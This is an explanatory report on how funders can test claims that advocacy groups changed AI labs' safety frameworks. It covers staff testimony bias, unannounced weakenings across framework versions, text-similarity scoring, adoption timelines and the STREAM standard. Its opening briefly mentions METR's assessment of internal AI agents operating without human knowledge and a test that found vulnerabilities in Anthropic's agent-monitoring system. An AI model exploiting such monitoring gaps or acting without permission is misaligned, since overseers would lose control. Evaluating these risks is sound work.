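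METR is unusually open about this pressure. Its spring 2026 pilot assessment of four labs examined the risk that their internal AI agents could start operating without human knowledge or permission. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's need for good working relationships with companies affected the project. METR let companies withdraw without public disclosure, contested relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR still stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report.

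A critic who advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, argues that evaluators in effect help with labs' public relations. Labs decide whether evaluators get access to a model, when they get it and what they may disclose. People at evaluation organizations have told the critic that they would lose this access if they spoke against the labs. The critic also knows of no case in which an outside evaluation stopped or delayed a release. On this view, a lab gets free testing and a reputation for openness and gives up almost nothing in return. ControlAI competes with evaluators for donations, and the critic recommends that donors support ControlAI instead.

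METR's list of evaluations partly supports the point about access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR says it takes no payment for this work, although labs give it free use of their models.

Defenders of evaluators reply that legislators can more easily require outside testing if competent testers already exist. An Illinois law of 2026 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, although the critic had objected that no law demands independent audits. Evaluators have also found real problems. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026 testing part of the system that monitors its AI agents, and found several previously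 unknown vulnerabilities. Five of the eight people who wrote the paper were at GovAI, which itself advises labs, but a lab's engineers can verify a vulnerability.

Both sides could be right, since the same evaluation can improve a lab's safety and its image. But lab staff would praise the evaluator in either case, so their praise doesn't help a funder tell the two apart. A list of the vulnerabilities and the dates the lab fixed them would help much more.

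An organization that criticizes labs can influence them without any employee acknowledging it. Suppose an evaluator and a campaign group each make many claims of influence, and half of each group's claims are true. Lab staff confirm 90% of the evaluator's true claims and 60% of its false ones, but only 10% of the campaign group's true claims and 2% of its false ones. Staff would then confirm 75% of the evaluator's claims and 6% of the campaign group's. A funder that judged influence by these rates would conclude that the evaluator was more than ten times as influential, even though the two groups' claims were equally likely to be true.

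If staff did not confirm a claim made by campaigners, a funder that used likelihood ratios would lower its probability only from 50% to 48%. If staff did confirm it, the funder would raise the probability to 83%, whereas the evaluator would get 60% from the same answer.

A public campaign by critics may also lead a lab to accept an adviser's moderate proposal that it had ignored before. Its staff would remember the adviser and might honestly give that person all the credit. A funder that acted on this testimony would expand the advisory work and cut the campaign that had made it effective. To avoid this, the funder should ask what made the lab willing to reconsider, as well as who wrote the proposal.

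### Remedies and their limits

Each bias needs its own remedy, and none of the remedies is complete.

| Source of error | What a funder can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship and courtesy | Ask the witness to rank several outside organizations by their effect on the policy | A ranking does not show whether any of them mattered |
| Past or hoped-for jobs | Ask about past employment and current applications | Nobody can check a private hope |
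| Donations | Ask about past gifts, including gifts through intermediaries | Witnesses may prefer not to say |
| The lab's wish to appear open | Ask what the change cost the lab and which proposals it rejected | Staff may not be free to discuss rejected proposals |
| Credit for oneself or the lab | Ask what colleagues and outsiders did before asking about the witness's own work | People still remember their own work best |
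| Confidentiality and legal caution | Ask the lab for written permission to talk, and record refusals separately from denials | The lab learns of the inquiry and may choose the witnesses |
| Company shares | Include former employees who have sold their shares | They may have old memories or a grievance |
| Resentment of critics | Describe the proposal without saying who made it | Staff will recognize a well-known campaign |
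| Memory and hindsight | Call soon after the change and ask for dated messages | A date does not reveal a motive |
| A partial view | Interview people who saw different stages of the decision | All of them may have missed the decisive conversation |

Some of these remedies conflict. Asking the lab for permission makes it safer for employees to talk, but they may speak more carefully because their employer knows about the call. A former employee with no shares lacks that financial bias but left before the latest drafts were written. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators agree on access, independence and legal protection with a lab before they begin work. Funders could ask for similar terms when they make a grant, before the lab knows whether the findings will be favorable.

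A funder can also estimate a witness's bias during the interview. It can ask about several real changes in the June framework, including one that the grantee doesn't claim and that the lab drafted before the two were in contact. If the witness credits the grantee with that change too, the funder should assume a higher rate of false confirmations and give less weight to the other credit the witness gives the grantee. One question gives only a rough estimate, and it won't catch a witness who is biased only about the change that matters most to the grant.

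## Comparing a lab's documents before and after the claimed influence

Suppose the person who wrote the framework in the invented case tells the funder that the two-week testing minimum was the grantee's idea. The funder still needs to know whether the minimum was new in June, how firmly it binds the lab and whether the lab has kept it since. The funder can settle these points from the lab's published documents, without relying on anyone's memory or goodwill.

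*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the first systematic comparison of this kind and covers the safety frameworks of all twelve developers that had published one. Zhu examined how much labs disclose when they revise a framework and did not study who had influenced the revisions, but a funder can follow most of the same steps to check for influence.

### Recovering every version

The funder first needs a list of every version of the lab's documents. Zhu began with the labs' framework pages and version histories, then searched announcements and the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages. Zhu did not treat a gap in the version numbers as proof that a version was missing. The collection lists 43 framework files and nine companion documents, such as Anthropic's separate compliance framework.

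For each file, the funder should record the source, the date on the document, the date of retrieval and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one comma produces a different hash, so the funder can tell whether the lab has since replaced the file by comparing the hashes of the old and new copies.

Zhu found nine files that labs had replaced with new text under the same web address or version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname in Google DeepMind's acknowledgments. But in March 2025 Meta changed two commitments in its framework and kept the version label 1.1. The framework had covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones, and the new file covered only models that exceed them. Meta also changed the condition under which it would not release a model.

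A smaller edit by xAI matters for influence claims. Its framework of 20 August 2025 listed organizations with which it had identified topics for a biological weapons filter. Two days later, xAI replaced the file and removed "AISI", an abbreviation used by government AI safety institutes, from the list. Zhu didn't count this as material, since it left xAI's commitments unchanged, and xAI may have been correcting a mistake. But a funder would need both files to know that xAI had listed "AISI" and then removed it.

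The funder can save work by using public archives. Zhu has released the whole collection with its hashes. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Open Terms Archive has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025. It covers companies' rules for using their products, so it will help more with claims about usage policies than with claims about safety frameworks.

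### Matching the commitments

The funder should next split each version into commitments and find each one's counterpart in the following version. It should match them by subject, because labs often move and renumber passages. Zhu then assigned each commitment one of six outcomes.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Retained | A lab renumbers a capability level but keeps the same obligation |
| Strengthened | A lab extends a minimum testing time from two weeks to three (invented) |
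| Weakened | Microsoft moved its discussions of how to improve its framework from every six months to at least every twelve |
| Removed | Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards |
| Relocated | Anthropic's plans for security audits survive, in a less detailed form, only in its compliance framework |
| Added | A lab introduces a two-week minimum where it had none (invented) |

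Zhu counts a change as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the lab will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording at the same strength is not material. Zhu ranks "must" and "will" as strongest, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "could". A present-tense statement such as "we give testers two weeks" counts as a full commitment, because policies often use that tense for standing promises.

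If a grantee claims success after asking a lab to write that outside testers "must" get two weeks, but the lab wrote that they "may" get two weeks, the lab has adopted the number but not the obligation. The funder should also check the lab's companion documents before concluding that the lab has dropped a commitment, because the lab may have moved it there.

### What labs' announcements leave out

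It is tempting to skip this work and read the lab's own summary of what changed. Zhu's results show why a funder shouldn't.

The study traced 710 commitment instances across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, from seven developers. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the lab's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. The account could be a changelog, a marked-up copy or an announcement. If it identified the change, Zhu coded the change as announced. If it named only the commitment or the type of commitment, without the direction or substance, the change was partially announced. Otherwise it was silent. The two headline rates are

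strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes.

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which left eight pairs with 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent and 134 partially announced, so the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. The rates depend on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu counted sections instead of single commitments, they fell to 49% and 20%.

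Longer accounts did not reliably disclose more of the changes. Anthropic explained version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in more than 14,000 words, but on the strict reading it left out 58 of the 86 material changes. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to leave out less, though eight pairs are too few to be sure. Only a redline, a copy that marks every edit, showed every change. For Anthropic's smaller revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes, while the written summaries left out two of them on the strict reading. The redline did not show whether those two changes made the policy stronger or weaker.

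Across all twelve pairs, 75% of changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. On the strict reading, 70% of these weakenings count as silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, at 33% and 30%. So labs mentioned both kinds of change about equally often but described the weakenings more vaguely. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, since changelog writers may be keener to describe new measures than loosened ones.

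Many grantees want labs to accept outside testing, but third-party involvement was the smallest category, with 20 material changes, 17 of them in revisions that had an account. The strict rate was 59%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 78%. In one of these changes, OpenAI dropped a promise from its December 2023 framework to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The April 2025 version has only a clause that lets OpenAI use third-party evaluations at its discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions the difference.

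A lab can also adopt a grantee's proposal without mentioning it in the announcement. On the strict reading, announcements omitted 62% of new commitments. A funder who searched only the announcement for the two-week minimum might wrongly conclude that the lab had ignored the proposal.

### How far to trust the coding

The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human coder. Zhu also designed the coding rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disputed cases. The other coders were versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, whose policy is one of those in the study. Because they followed Zhu's rules, their agreement shows that the rules can be applied consistently but doesn't show whether the rules are right.

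The models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and what kind it was, but much less on whether a lab had announced it. On the announcement question, two models that coded a sample of 50 commitments scored 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the minimum for even tentative conclusions in the method's standard textbook. Nearly all the disagreements were between "announced" and "partially announced".

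Disagreements of that kind affect only the strict rate, and only slightly. In the sample, the two models' coding gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, against 58% for Zhu's. The lenient rate depends only on which changes count as silent. The two models' coding matched Zhu's on this for 94% of the changes in the sample, but Zhu had earlier moved 84 changes from silent to partially announced while rechecking disputed cases. The lenient rate then fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. A funder checking one claim doesn't have to rely on either rate, because it can read both versions of the relevant sentence. It would still be sensible to ask a second person, who doesn't know what the grantee claimed, to code the same passages.

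### Whether the commitment survives

A grantee usually reports a success once, soon after the lab publishes the commitment. The lab may later weaken or delete it, so the funder has to check the document again at each grant renewal.

The 75% figure leaves out commitments that did not change, so it overstates the chance that this will happen. By Zhu's counts, 230 of the 536 commitments in the earlier versions (43%) were weaker, missing or in another document in the next version. Even 43% is probably too high for a typical revision, because the twelve pairs leave out Anthropic's small redlined updates. In the update from version 3.0 to 3.1, for example, 56 of the 60 commitments did not change. But a major revision can change almost everything. Only nine of the 69 commitments in Anthropic's version 2.2 reached version 3.0 without a material change.

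The history of Anthropic's promise to pause shows why funders should compare every version of a policy. Version 1.0 committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not keep up with its safety procedures. In October 2024, Anthropic softened this in version 2.0, which said it would instead "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. Version 2.2 still contained a narrower promise to pause training if security was inadequate. Anthropic openly gave up the unilateral promise in version 3.0 and explained why at length, so a funder checking METR's influence might wrongly assume that the original promise had stood until then.

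*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) covers two other labs that revised their frameworks during the assessment. xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to letting outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version, xAI said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted copies of its publications. It also replaced a promise to immediately notify law enforcement with a statement that it "may notify" them. If a grantee had reported the February text as a success, its claim would have been out of date within six months.

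In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind promised that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, would inform updates to its safety arguments. Under version 3.0, the company "may" update them if it considers this necessary. The new version also replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. One threshold had used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example, and the revised threshold has no number, although Google DeepMind's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened".

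Stelling and colleagues listed only changes that lowered the labs' scores, so their lists leave out changes that strengthened commitments. In Zhu's fuller count, the same xAI revision weakened, removed or relocated 17 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 7. The corresponding figures for Google DeepMind are 17, 7 and 8. Google DeepMind's next revision strengthened 10 commitments and weakened 6. A grantee's proposal could therefore disappear from one version and return in a later one.

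### Comparing the wording with the proposal

Once the funder knows what changed, it can compare the new text with what the grantee asked for. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of public comments on American regulations, sorts matches between a comment and the final rule into "directly taken up", "responsive", "topic only" and "opposed". For the two-week minimum, a framework that required at least two weeks would count as "directly taken up", a promise of "adequate time" as "responsive", and a general sentence about outside testing as "topic only".

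The funder needs the proposal as the lab received it. Researchers who study lobbying often don't have access to such documents. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* relied on a leak, comparing nearly 1,000 proposals from a business group with state laws. A funder can ask the grantee for it, but should request the original email with its attachment, because a grantee that reconstructs its proposal later may unconsciously make it more like what the lab adopted.

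Software can help when the documents are long. One common measure, cosine similarity, compares how often each word occurs in two texts. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times word i appears in texts a and b, then

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

The result is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015) used it to compare American state laws with bills that interest groups had written for legislators to copy. Oklahoma's 2011 law on the use of force in self-defence scored 0.948 against a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group, and whole passages were identical.

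An invented example shows how the measure can mislead. The grantee proposes, "Outside testers must get two weeks with each new model." One lab writes, "Outside testers may get two weeks with each new model." Each sentence has ten words, and they share nine, so the similarity is 9 / (√10 × √10), or 0.9, although the lab has promised nothing. A second lab writes, "External evaluators will have a minimum of 14 days before release." This lab has adopted the proposal in substance, but its sentence scores 0 because it shares no words with the proposal.

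Cosine similarity also ignores word order. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) used a method from genetics that finds long matching sequences. The method adds points for matching words and subtracts them for mismatches and gaps, so a small edit doesn't break the match. In a database of about 500,000 state bills, high scores were a reliable sign that two bills dealt with the same policy, but most pairs on the same policy did not score highly. A long copied passage is therefore strong evidence of a link between texts, while the lack of one is weak evidence against it.

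Newer methods try to compare meaning. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) describes models trained on 4,721 pairs of legislative texts that people had sorted into five classes of similarity. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) compared lobby groups' position papers with politicians' speeches. They had no record of who had influenced whom, so they checked the links they found against retweets and publicly disclosed meetings. Their best method scored 0.77, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the method could predict contact or public agreement, which can occur without influence because politicians often meet lobbyists who already agree with them.

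A similarity score for a whole document is rarely useful, because one borrowed sentence in a 40-page safety framework would barely change its similarity to a grantee's proposal. The US Affordable Care Act (Obamacare) passed as a bill that had begun as a tax measure for military homeowners, so the researchers featured in The Monkey Cage's *Where Did the Affordable Care Act Come From?* (2013) traced individual provisions instead of whole bills. For most influence claims, a person can read the few relevant sentences in an afternoon. Software is more useful for searching other documents for the same words.

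### Other sources of the same words

That search is essential because a lab and a grantee can use the same words without either having copied the other. Even in the ALEC case, a score of 0.948 does not establish that all the shared language came from ALEC. Florida adopted a similar provision in 2005, before ALEC promoted its model bill, so Oklahoma's legislators could have taken some of the language from Florida. Jansa and Garrett found that ALEC was the most central source in the network of similar laws, which is evidence of its overall influence but does not identify the source of each passage.

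Labs increasingly take wording from laws. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, commits signatories to defining risk tiers for "each identified systemic risk". xAI's framework of June 2026 contains the same four words in its new rule for deciding which risks are acceptable. If a grantee had sent xAI a proposal written in the Code's language, a text comparison would have matched the proposal to the framework, but the Code would be the likelier source. Zhu found that a passage on revisions in Anthropic's compliance framework follows the wording of California's SB 53 almost exactly.

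Labs sometimes cite the law in their changelogs as the reason for a change. Microsoft, for example, described a change to its review schedule as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A grantee that had recommended annual reviews would need strong evidence to claim credit for that change.

A lab may also have copied a new element of its framework from competitors. In its December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks, METR found safeguards for deployed models in all twelve, conditions for halting development in eight, and commitments to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing in seven. METR may still have influenced a lab that copied one of these elements, by influencing the competitor first, but an organization that repeated an already common recommendation has a much weaker claim to influence.

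Many organizations may also have sent the lab the same text. *DOCKET* describes campaigns in which thousands of people submit nearly identical comments from a template. If ten nonprofits sign a joint letter and the lab adopts a sentence from it, the wording can show that the letter mattered but not which signatory was responsible.

The rarest words are therefore the most informative. Linder and colleagues gave less weight to passages that resembled many others in their database, because legal boilerplate is common. A funder can do the same by searching for the grantee's phrases in relevant laws, other labs' frameworks and the lab's own earlier documents. In an invented example, a funder starts with a 50% probability that the grantee influenced the lab. If a shared phrase also appears in the EU Code, the funder might expect to find it 80% of the time if the grantee had influenced the lab and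 60% of the time if it had not, so finding it raises the probability only to 57%. If the phrase appears nowhere else, those figures might be 30% and 2%, and the probability rises to 94%.

A grantee can also change a lab's policy even if the lab's documents share no wording with the grantee's. Lawyers may rewrite the proposal, or a safety researcher may pass on the idea without the text. The lab might include the proposal in a confidential draft and remove it before publication, or adopt it as an internal procedure that never appears in the framework.

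The researchers who assessed the twelve labs worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and they disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates. G42 came third in the assessment and scored 90% for its commitments to annual external audits. The disclosure establishes that SaferAI took part, and the high score means that G42's text matches what SaferAI wants on audits, but neither shows that SaferAI proposed the audits. G42 may have already planned them, or hired SaferAI because their views matched. A draft from before SaferAI's involvement would be much better evidence of whether SaferAI proposed them.

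### What the lab writes and what it does

A matching text may still have no effect on the lab's conduct. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to share evaluation results. A lab may also follow a practice that its framework doesn't mention. Anthropic described in 2022 how it searched for unknown risks by letting testers explore a model freely. If a practice like that is missing from the framework, outsiders can't tell whether the company has stopped doing it or just hasn't written it down. So the omission doesn't refute a grantee's claim to have changed the practice.

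The same promise can also mean different things in practice. Two labs could both give testers two weeks, but one might provide the finished model and the other an early version with low usage limits.

To check what the lab did in practice, the funder should read the system cards and the testers' own reports rather than the framework. For the two-week minimum, it would look for when testers gained and lost access, which version they tested and whether the lab released the model before they finished. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that this information was often missing. System cards frequently mentioned outside testers only in general terms, and the conditions of access were in private contracts. They also reported that testers rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days, so a two-week minimum would have given many of them more time.

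Some labs do not usually name their testers. Brundage and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind was one of them as of January 2026, and that outsiders typically could not tell whether the testers were free to discuss the work. Google DeepMind has since named Apollo Research in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey. But if a lab's system card doesn't name a tester, a grantee may have done exactly the work it claims and have no public evidence of it. The funder should then ask the lab to confirm the work privately.

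### What labs must publish about a revision

California and the EU now require labs to explain revisions, though not in enough detail to settle most influence claims. California's SB 53 requires a lab to publish its revised framework and a justification within 30 days, but only if the change is a "material modification", which the law doesn't define. The law allows fines of up to $1 million when a lab violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues think it is unclear what would count as a violation.

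The EU Code requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must include a changelog with each update explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The funder might not see these updates unless the lab also publishes them.

Neither set of rules requires a list of every changed commitment. A lab could comply by writing "we made our testing provisions more flexible", which would not tell the funder that a two-week minimum had been removed. Zhu found no sign that the new duties had made labs' accounts more complete. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions published before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five published after it, but eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. Zhu proposes requiring labs to list each material change and its direction. This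 would make it much easier to check whether a proposal was adopted and whether it survived, but not who had suggested it.

Labs do not publish their drafts, rejected options and internal comments, and even published versions can become unavailable. The changelog for Anthropic's compliance framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but when Zhu collected the documents, the first three were no longer on the site that had hosted them. Readers therefore could not check Anthropic's description of its changes against the earlier texts. A grantee that claimed to have influenced one of those versions would need to have saved its own copy.

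## Building a timeline of adoption

In the invented case, the lab's published documents date the two-week testing minimum to June but don't show when the lab decided on it. If the policy team settled on two weeks in February, the grantee's March email can't have caused the decision, even if the wording matches exactly. A funder therefore needs a timeline from the grantee's first draft to the first model the lab tested under the new rule.

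### Six dates

| Date | Best record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| First draft of the proposal | The file's version history, or an early copy sent to someone else | Copying a file can reset its date |
| First contact with the lab | An email that both sides still have | An earlier conversation may have left no trace |
| Publication | A preprint server or web archive | Lab staff may have read a draft months before |
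| Internal decision | Minutes or a dated draft | Outsiders rarely see either, and witnesses may remember the announcement instead |
| Published change | The lab's version list, checked against archived copies | The lab may have changed its practice earlier |
| First use | A system card or a tester's own report | The lab may have used the practice before without reporting it |

The public dates are the easiest to find. Google DeepMind, for example, lists four versions of its safety framework, from 17 May 2024 to 17 April 2026. Version 3.0 came out on 22 September 2025, and the company applied it two months later in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). A policy's first use can reveal an effect that its wording left unclear. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had set off the company's early warning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gemini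 3 Pro did not set it off under the new framework, which Google DeepMind describes as better calibrated to real-world harm. The company still kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

Contact dates are more reliable when the grantee and the lab publish them separately. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could help someone misuse biology, had access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated 23 April. If SecureBio claimed that its assessment had changed the safeguards in place at release, a funder could ask what changed between 2 and 23 April.

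The date of the internal decision is the most important one and the hardest to get. The decision may have several dates, because one person writes a number into a draft, a lawyer accepts it, and an executive approves the whole document weeks later. The funder should ask for the earliest record of the number as well as the date of approval.

### Dates that came out in court

Lawsuits occasionally make such dates public. In June 2025, in the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup described how Anthropic had acquired books to train its models. The company downloaded millions of pirated copies in 2021 and 2022. In February 2024 it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project to obtain books in bulk, and it later bought and scanned print copies. Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, six months after the hire, so their suit did not prompt the company to start looking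 for another source of books. But authors had already sued OpenAI in 2023, so legal pressure on a competitor could still have played a part.

An older example is an email that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever sent to Elon Musk in January 2016, saying it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. OpenAI published the email in March 2024 to defend itself against a lawsuit by Musk. If an organization claimed that its warnings in 2018 gave OpenAI the idea of holding back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, the email would show that one of the company's leaders had favoured less openness three years before that decision. The warnings might still have affected when and how OpenAI acted on that view.

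Lab staff wrote many of these records long before anyone asked about influence, but the parties choose the documents that help them win. The Sutskever email also took eight years to appear, while a funder usually has to decide on a renewal within two or three.

### Why publishing first proves little

Grantees often point out that they published a proposal before a lab adopted it. This is a weak hoop test, because organizations publish so many recommendations that almost any change a lab makes will resemble an earlier recommendation. Suppose a funder thinks publication would come first 95% of the time if the grantee had influenced the lab and 80% if it had not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which raises a 50% probability of influence only to 54%.

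A claim of influence may be true even if the lab used the work before it was published, because grantees often share their work privately first. SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well models solve problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI reported VCT results in its o3 system card of 16 April 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that SecureBio published its recommended method only after the system card came out, and that OpenAI had used an early variant with slightly different questions. Someone who compared only the public dates might conclude that OpenAI could not have got the test from SecureBio.

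The timeline should therefore show whether the grantee's first contact with the lab came before the lab's internal decision. If the public dates don't support a grantee's claim, the grantee can always say it had an earlier conversation with the lab, so the funder should ask for a message from the time or confirmation from the person at the lab.

### Tracing STREAM

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its distinctive name makes it easier to trace than most proposals. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published the first version, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in August 2025. Seven of the eight authors worked at GovAI, METR, SecureBio or Stanford, the eighth was independent, and none gave a lab as their affiliation.

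The paper drew heavily on a 2024 checklist by Luca Righetti, one of its authors. Before publication, the authors also revised the standard in response to comments from 23 outside experts, some of them at frontier labs. Some lab staff therefore knew the criteria before they became public in August, and a lab could have acted on them earlier.

The labs may also have influenced the standard. McCaslin and colleagues changed or removed criteria that reviewers thought might be sensitive, and tried not to demand much more work than a rigorous test already involves. If a lab now meets a criterion, its own staff may have suggested it, or approved it because the lab already planned to meet it.

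To measure adoption, a funder needs to know what labs reported before STREAM. Reed and colleagues scored three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. STREAM has 28 criteria, or 23 if alternatives count once (such as those for human and automated grading). At least one of the three reports met 16 of the 23 at least partly, and eight of those fully. Scores varied even within a report. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of o3, but only 8 of 22 for another.

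If a later report met any of those 16 criteria, the lab might have copied a competitor. For example, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its VCT results but no human scores to compare them with, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Meeting any of the other seven criteria would be better evidence of influence, since none of the three reports met them. They include giving an example question, describing in full how testers drew out the model's best performance (elicitation), and stating what results would have changed the lab's conclusion.

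Even those seven have other possible sources. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, came out in March, five months before STREAM. It already listed examples of tasks among the details that labs could make public, but it reserved in-depth descriptions of methods for trusted networks. A newly published example question could therefore come from either document, while a full public account of elicitation would be better evidence of STREAM's influence. The EU's legal duties for developers of general-purpose models also took effect in August 2025, the month STREAM appeared, so simply comparing reports from before and after that month cannot separate STREAM's influence from the law's.

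The public record since then shows little adoption. Searches for STREAM by name turn up no system card that cites it. Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro does not mention STREAM in its section on chemical and biological risks. In that section, the company explains that it shuffled the answer choices and asked each question several times, but it gives no example question and does not say what results would have changed its conclusion.

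The organizations behind the standard don't make large claims for it either. GovAI writes in its annual report for 2025 that its researchers "proposed" STREAM. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe 2026) reports that five labs cited SecureBio's tests in system cards or safety frameworks, but it doesn't mention STREAM, although Donoughe co-wrote the standard. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that biological evaluations are hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. These differences would be surprising if labs had adopted STREAM as a common standard.

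The evidence supports the claim that labs received the standard, and probably that the lab staff who commented considered it, but not that any lab adopted it. A lab could still be following the criteria without naming them. To find out, someone would have to score newer system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI in the same way as the three from spring 2025. All three people who scored those reports had helped to write the standard, so a funder should have someone else do the new scoring. If possible, the funder should also have the dates removed from the reports first.

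Tests are easier to trace than reporting standards because a lab has to name a test to report a score on it. SecureBio also licenses its tests to several labs, and those licences are dated. But a lab can name a test after using an easier version of it, so the name alone can overstate adoption. The version of VCT in OpenAI's o3 system card asked for a single correct answer. SecureBio later recommended asking for all the correct answers, which is much harder. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the easier version, but o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% on the harder one, so the results OpenAI reported didn't show that the model's virology skills had improved.

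Knowing the name of a test may also not show how it reached the lab. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*, Meta tested its model Muse Spark with PropensityBench, which researchers at the university developed with the company Scale AI. Meta had bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025 and hired its chief executive to lead Meta's AI work. The test may well have reached Meta through Scale AI, so a funder of the university's research should be careful about crediting the university for Meta's use of it.

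### Comparing labs

A funder can also check whether labs that the grantee never contacted made the same change at the same time, which would suggest a shared cause such as a law. In the invented case, the funder might estimate a 15% chance that two such labs would introduce a two-week minimum in the same month as the first lab if the grantee's email caused the first lab's change, and a 60% chance if it did not. If the two labs do introduce the minimum that month, the likelihood ratio is 0.25 and the probability of influence falls from 50% to 20%. If they do not, the probability rises to 68%.

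The order of the changes matters because ideas spread between labs. If the lab a grantee worked with changed first, and two others followed five months later and cited its framework, the grantee might have influenced all three. If that lab changed last, it may have copied the others.

METR has compared labs' safety policies, and one edition of its comparison listed nine policies with capability thresholds. A funder could add the date each lab first included thresholds, then look for changes clustered around a legal deadline. For example, five labs updated their frameworks shortly before American and European rules took effect.

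The comparison depends on the funder knowing who talked to whom. For STREAM, the funder would need to know which labs employed the reviewers. Reed and colleagues also sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind their draft assessments before publishing them in October 2025, so none of the three could serve as a lab without contact after that. Grantees also tend to approach the labs most willing to listen, and those labs might have changed first anyway.

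### How many months the grantee gained

A grantee can add value by getting a lab to make a change sooner, even if the lab would eventually have made it anyway. The evaluators in Uganda treated speeding up a decision and shaping it as separate effects, and a funder can estimate how much sooner the change happened because of the grantee.

Suppose a lab adopts a practice in month 6 of a 36-month period, which gives it 30 months of use. The funder thinks there is a 40% chance that the lab would otherwise not have adopted the practice in that period, a 40% chance that it would have done so 12 months later, and a 20% chance that nothing would have been different. The expected gain is

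0.4 × 30 + 0.4 × 12 + 0.2 × 0 = 16.8 months.

The chance that the lab would never have adopted the practice contributes 12 of the 16.8 months, so the funder should test that number first. Changing it means changing at least one of the other two probabilities, because the three must add up to 100%. The table shows the result if the other two keep their original ratio of two to one, and if the chance of a 12-month delay stays at 40%.

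| Chance of no adoption without the grantee | Gain if the other two chances stay at 2 to 1 | Gain if the chance of a 12-month delay stays at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.2 months | 7.8 months |
| 20% | 12.4 months | 10.8 months |
| 40% | 16.8 months | 16.8 months |
| 60% | 21.2 months | 22.8 months |

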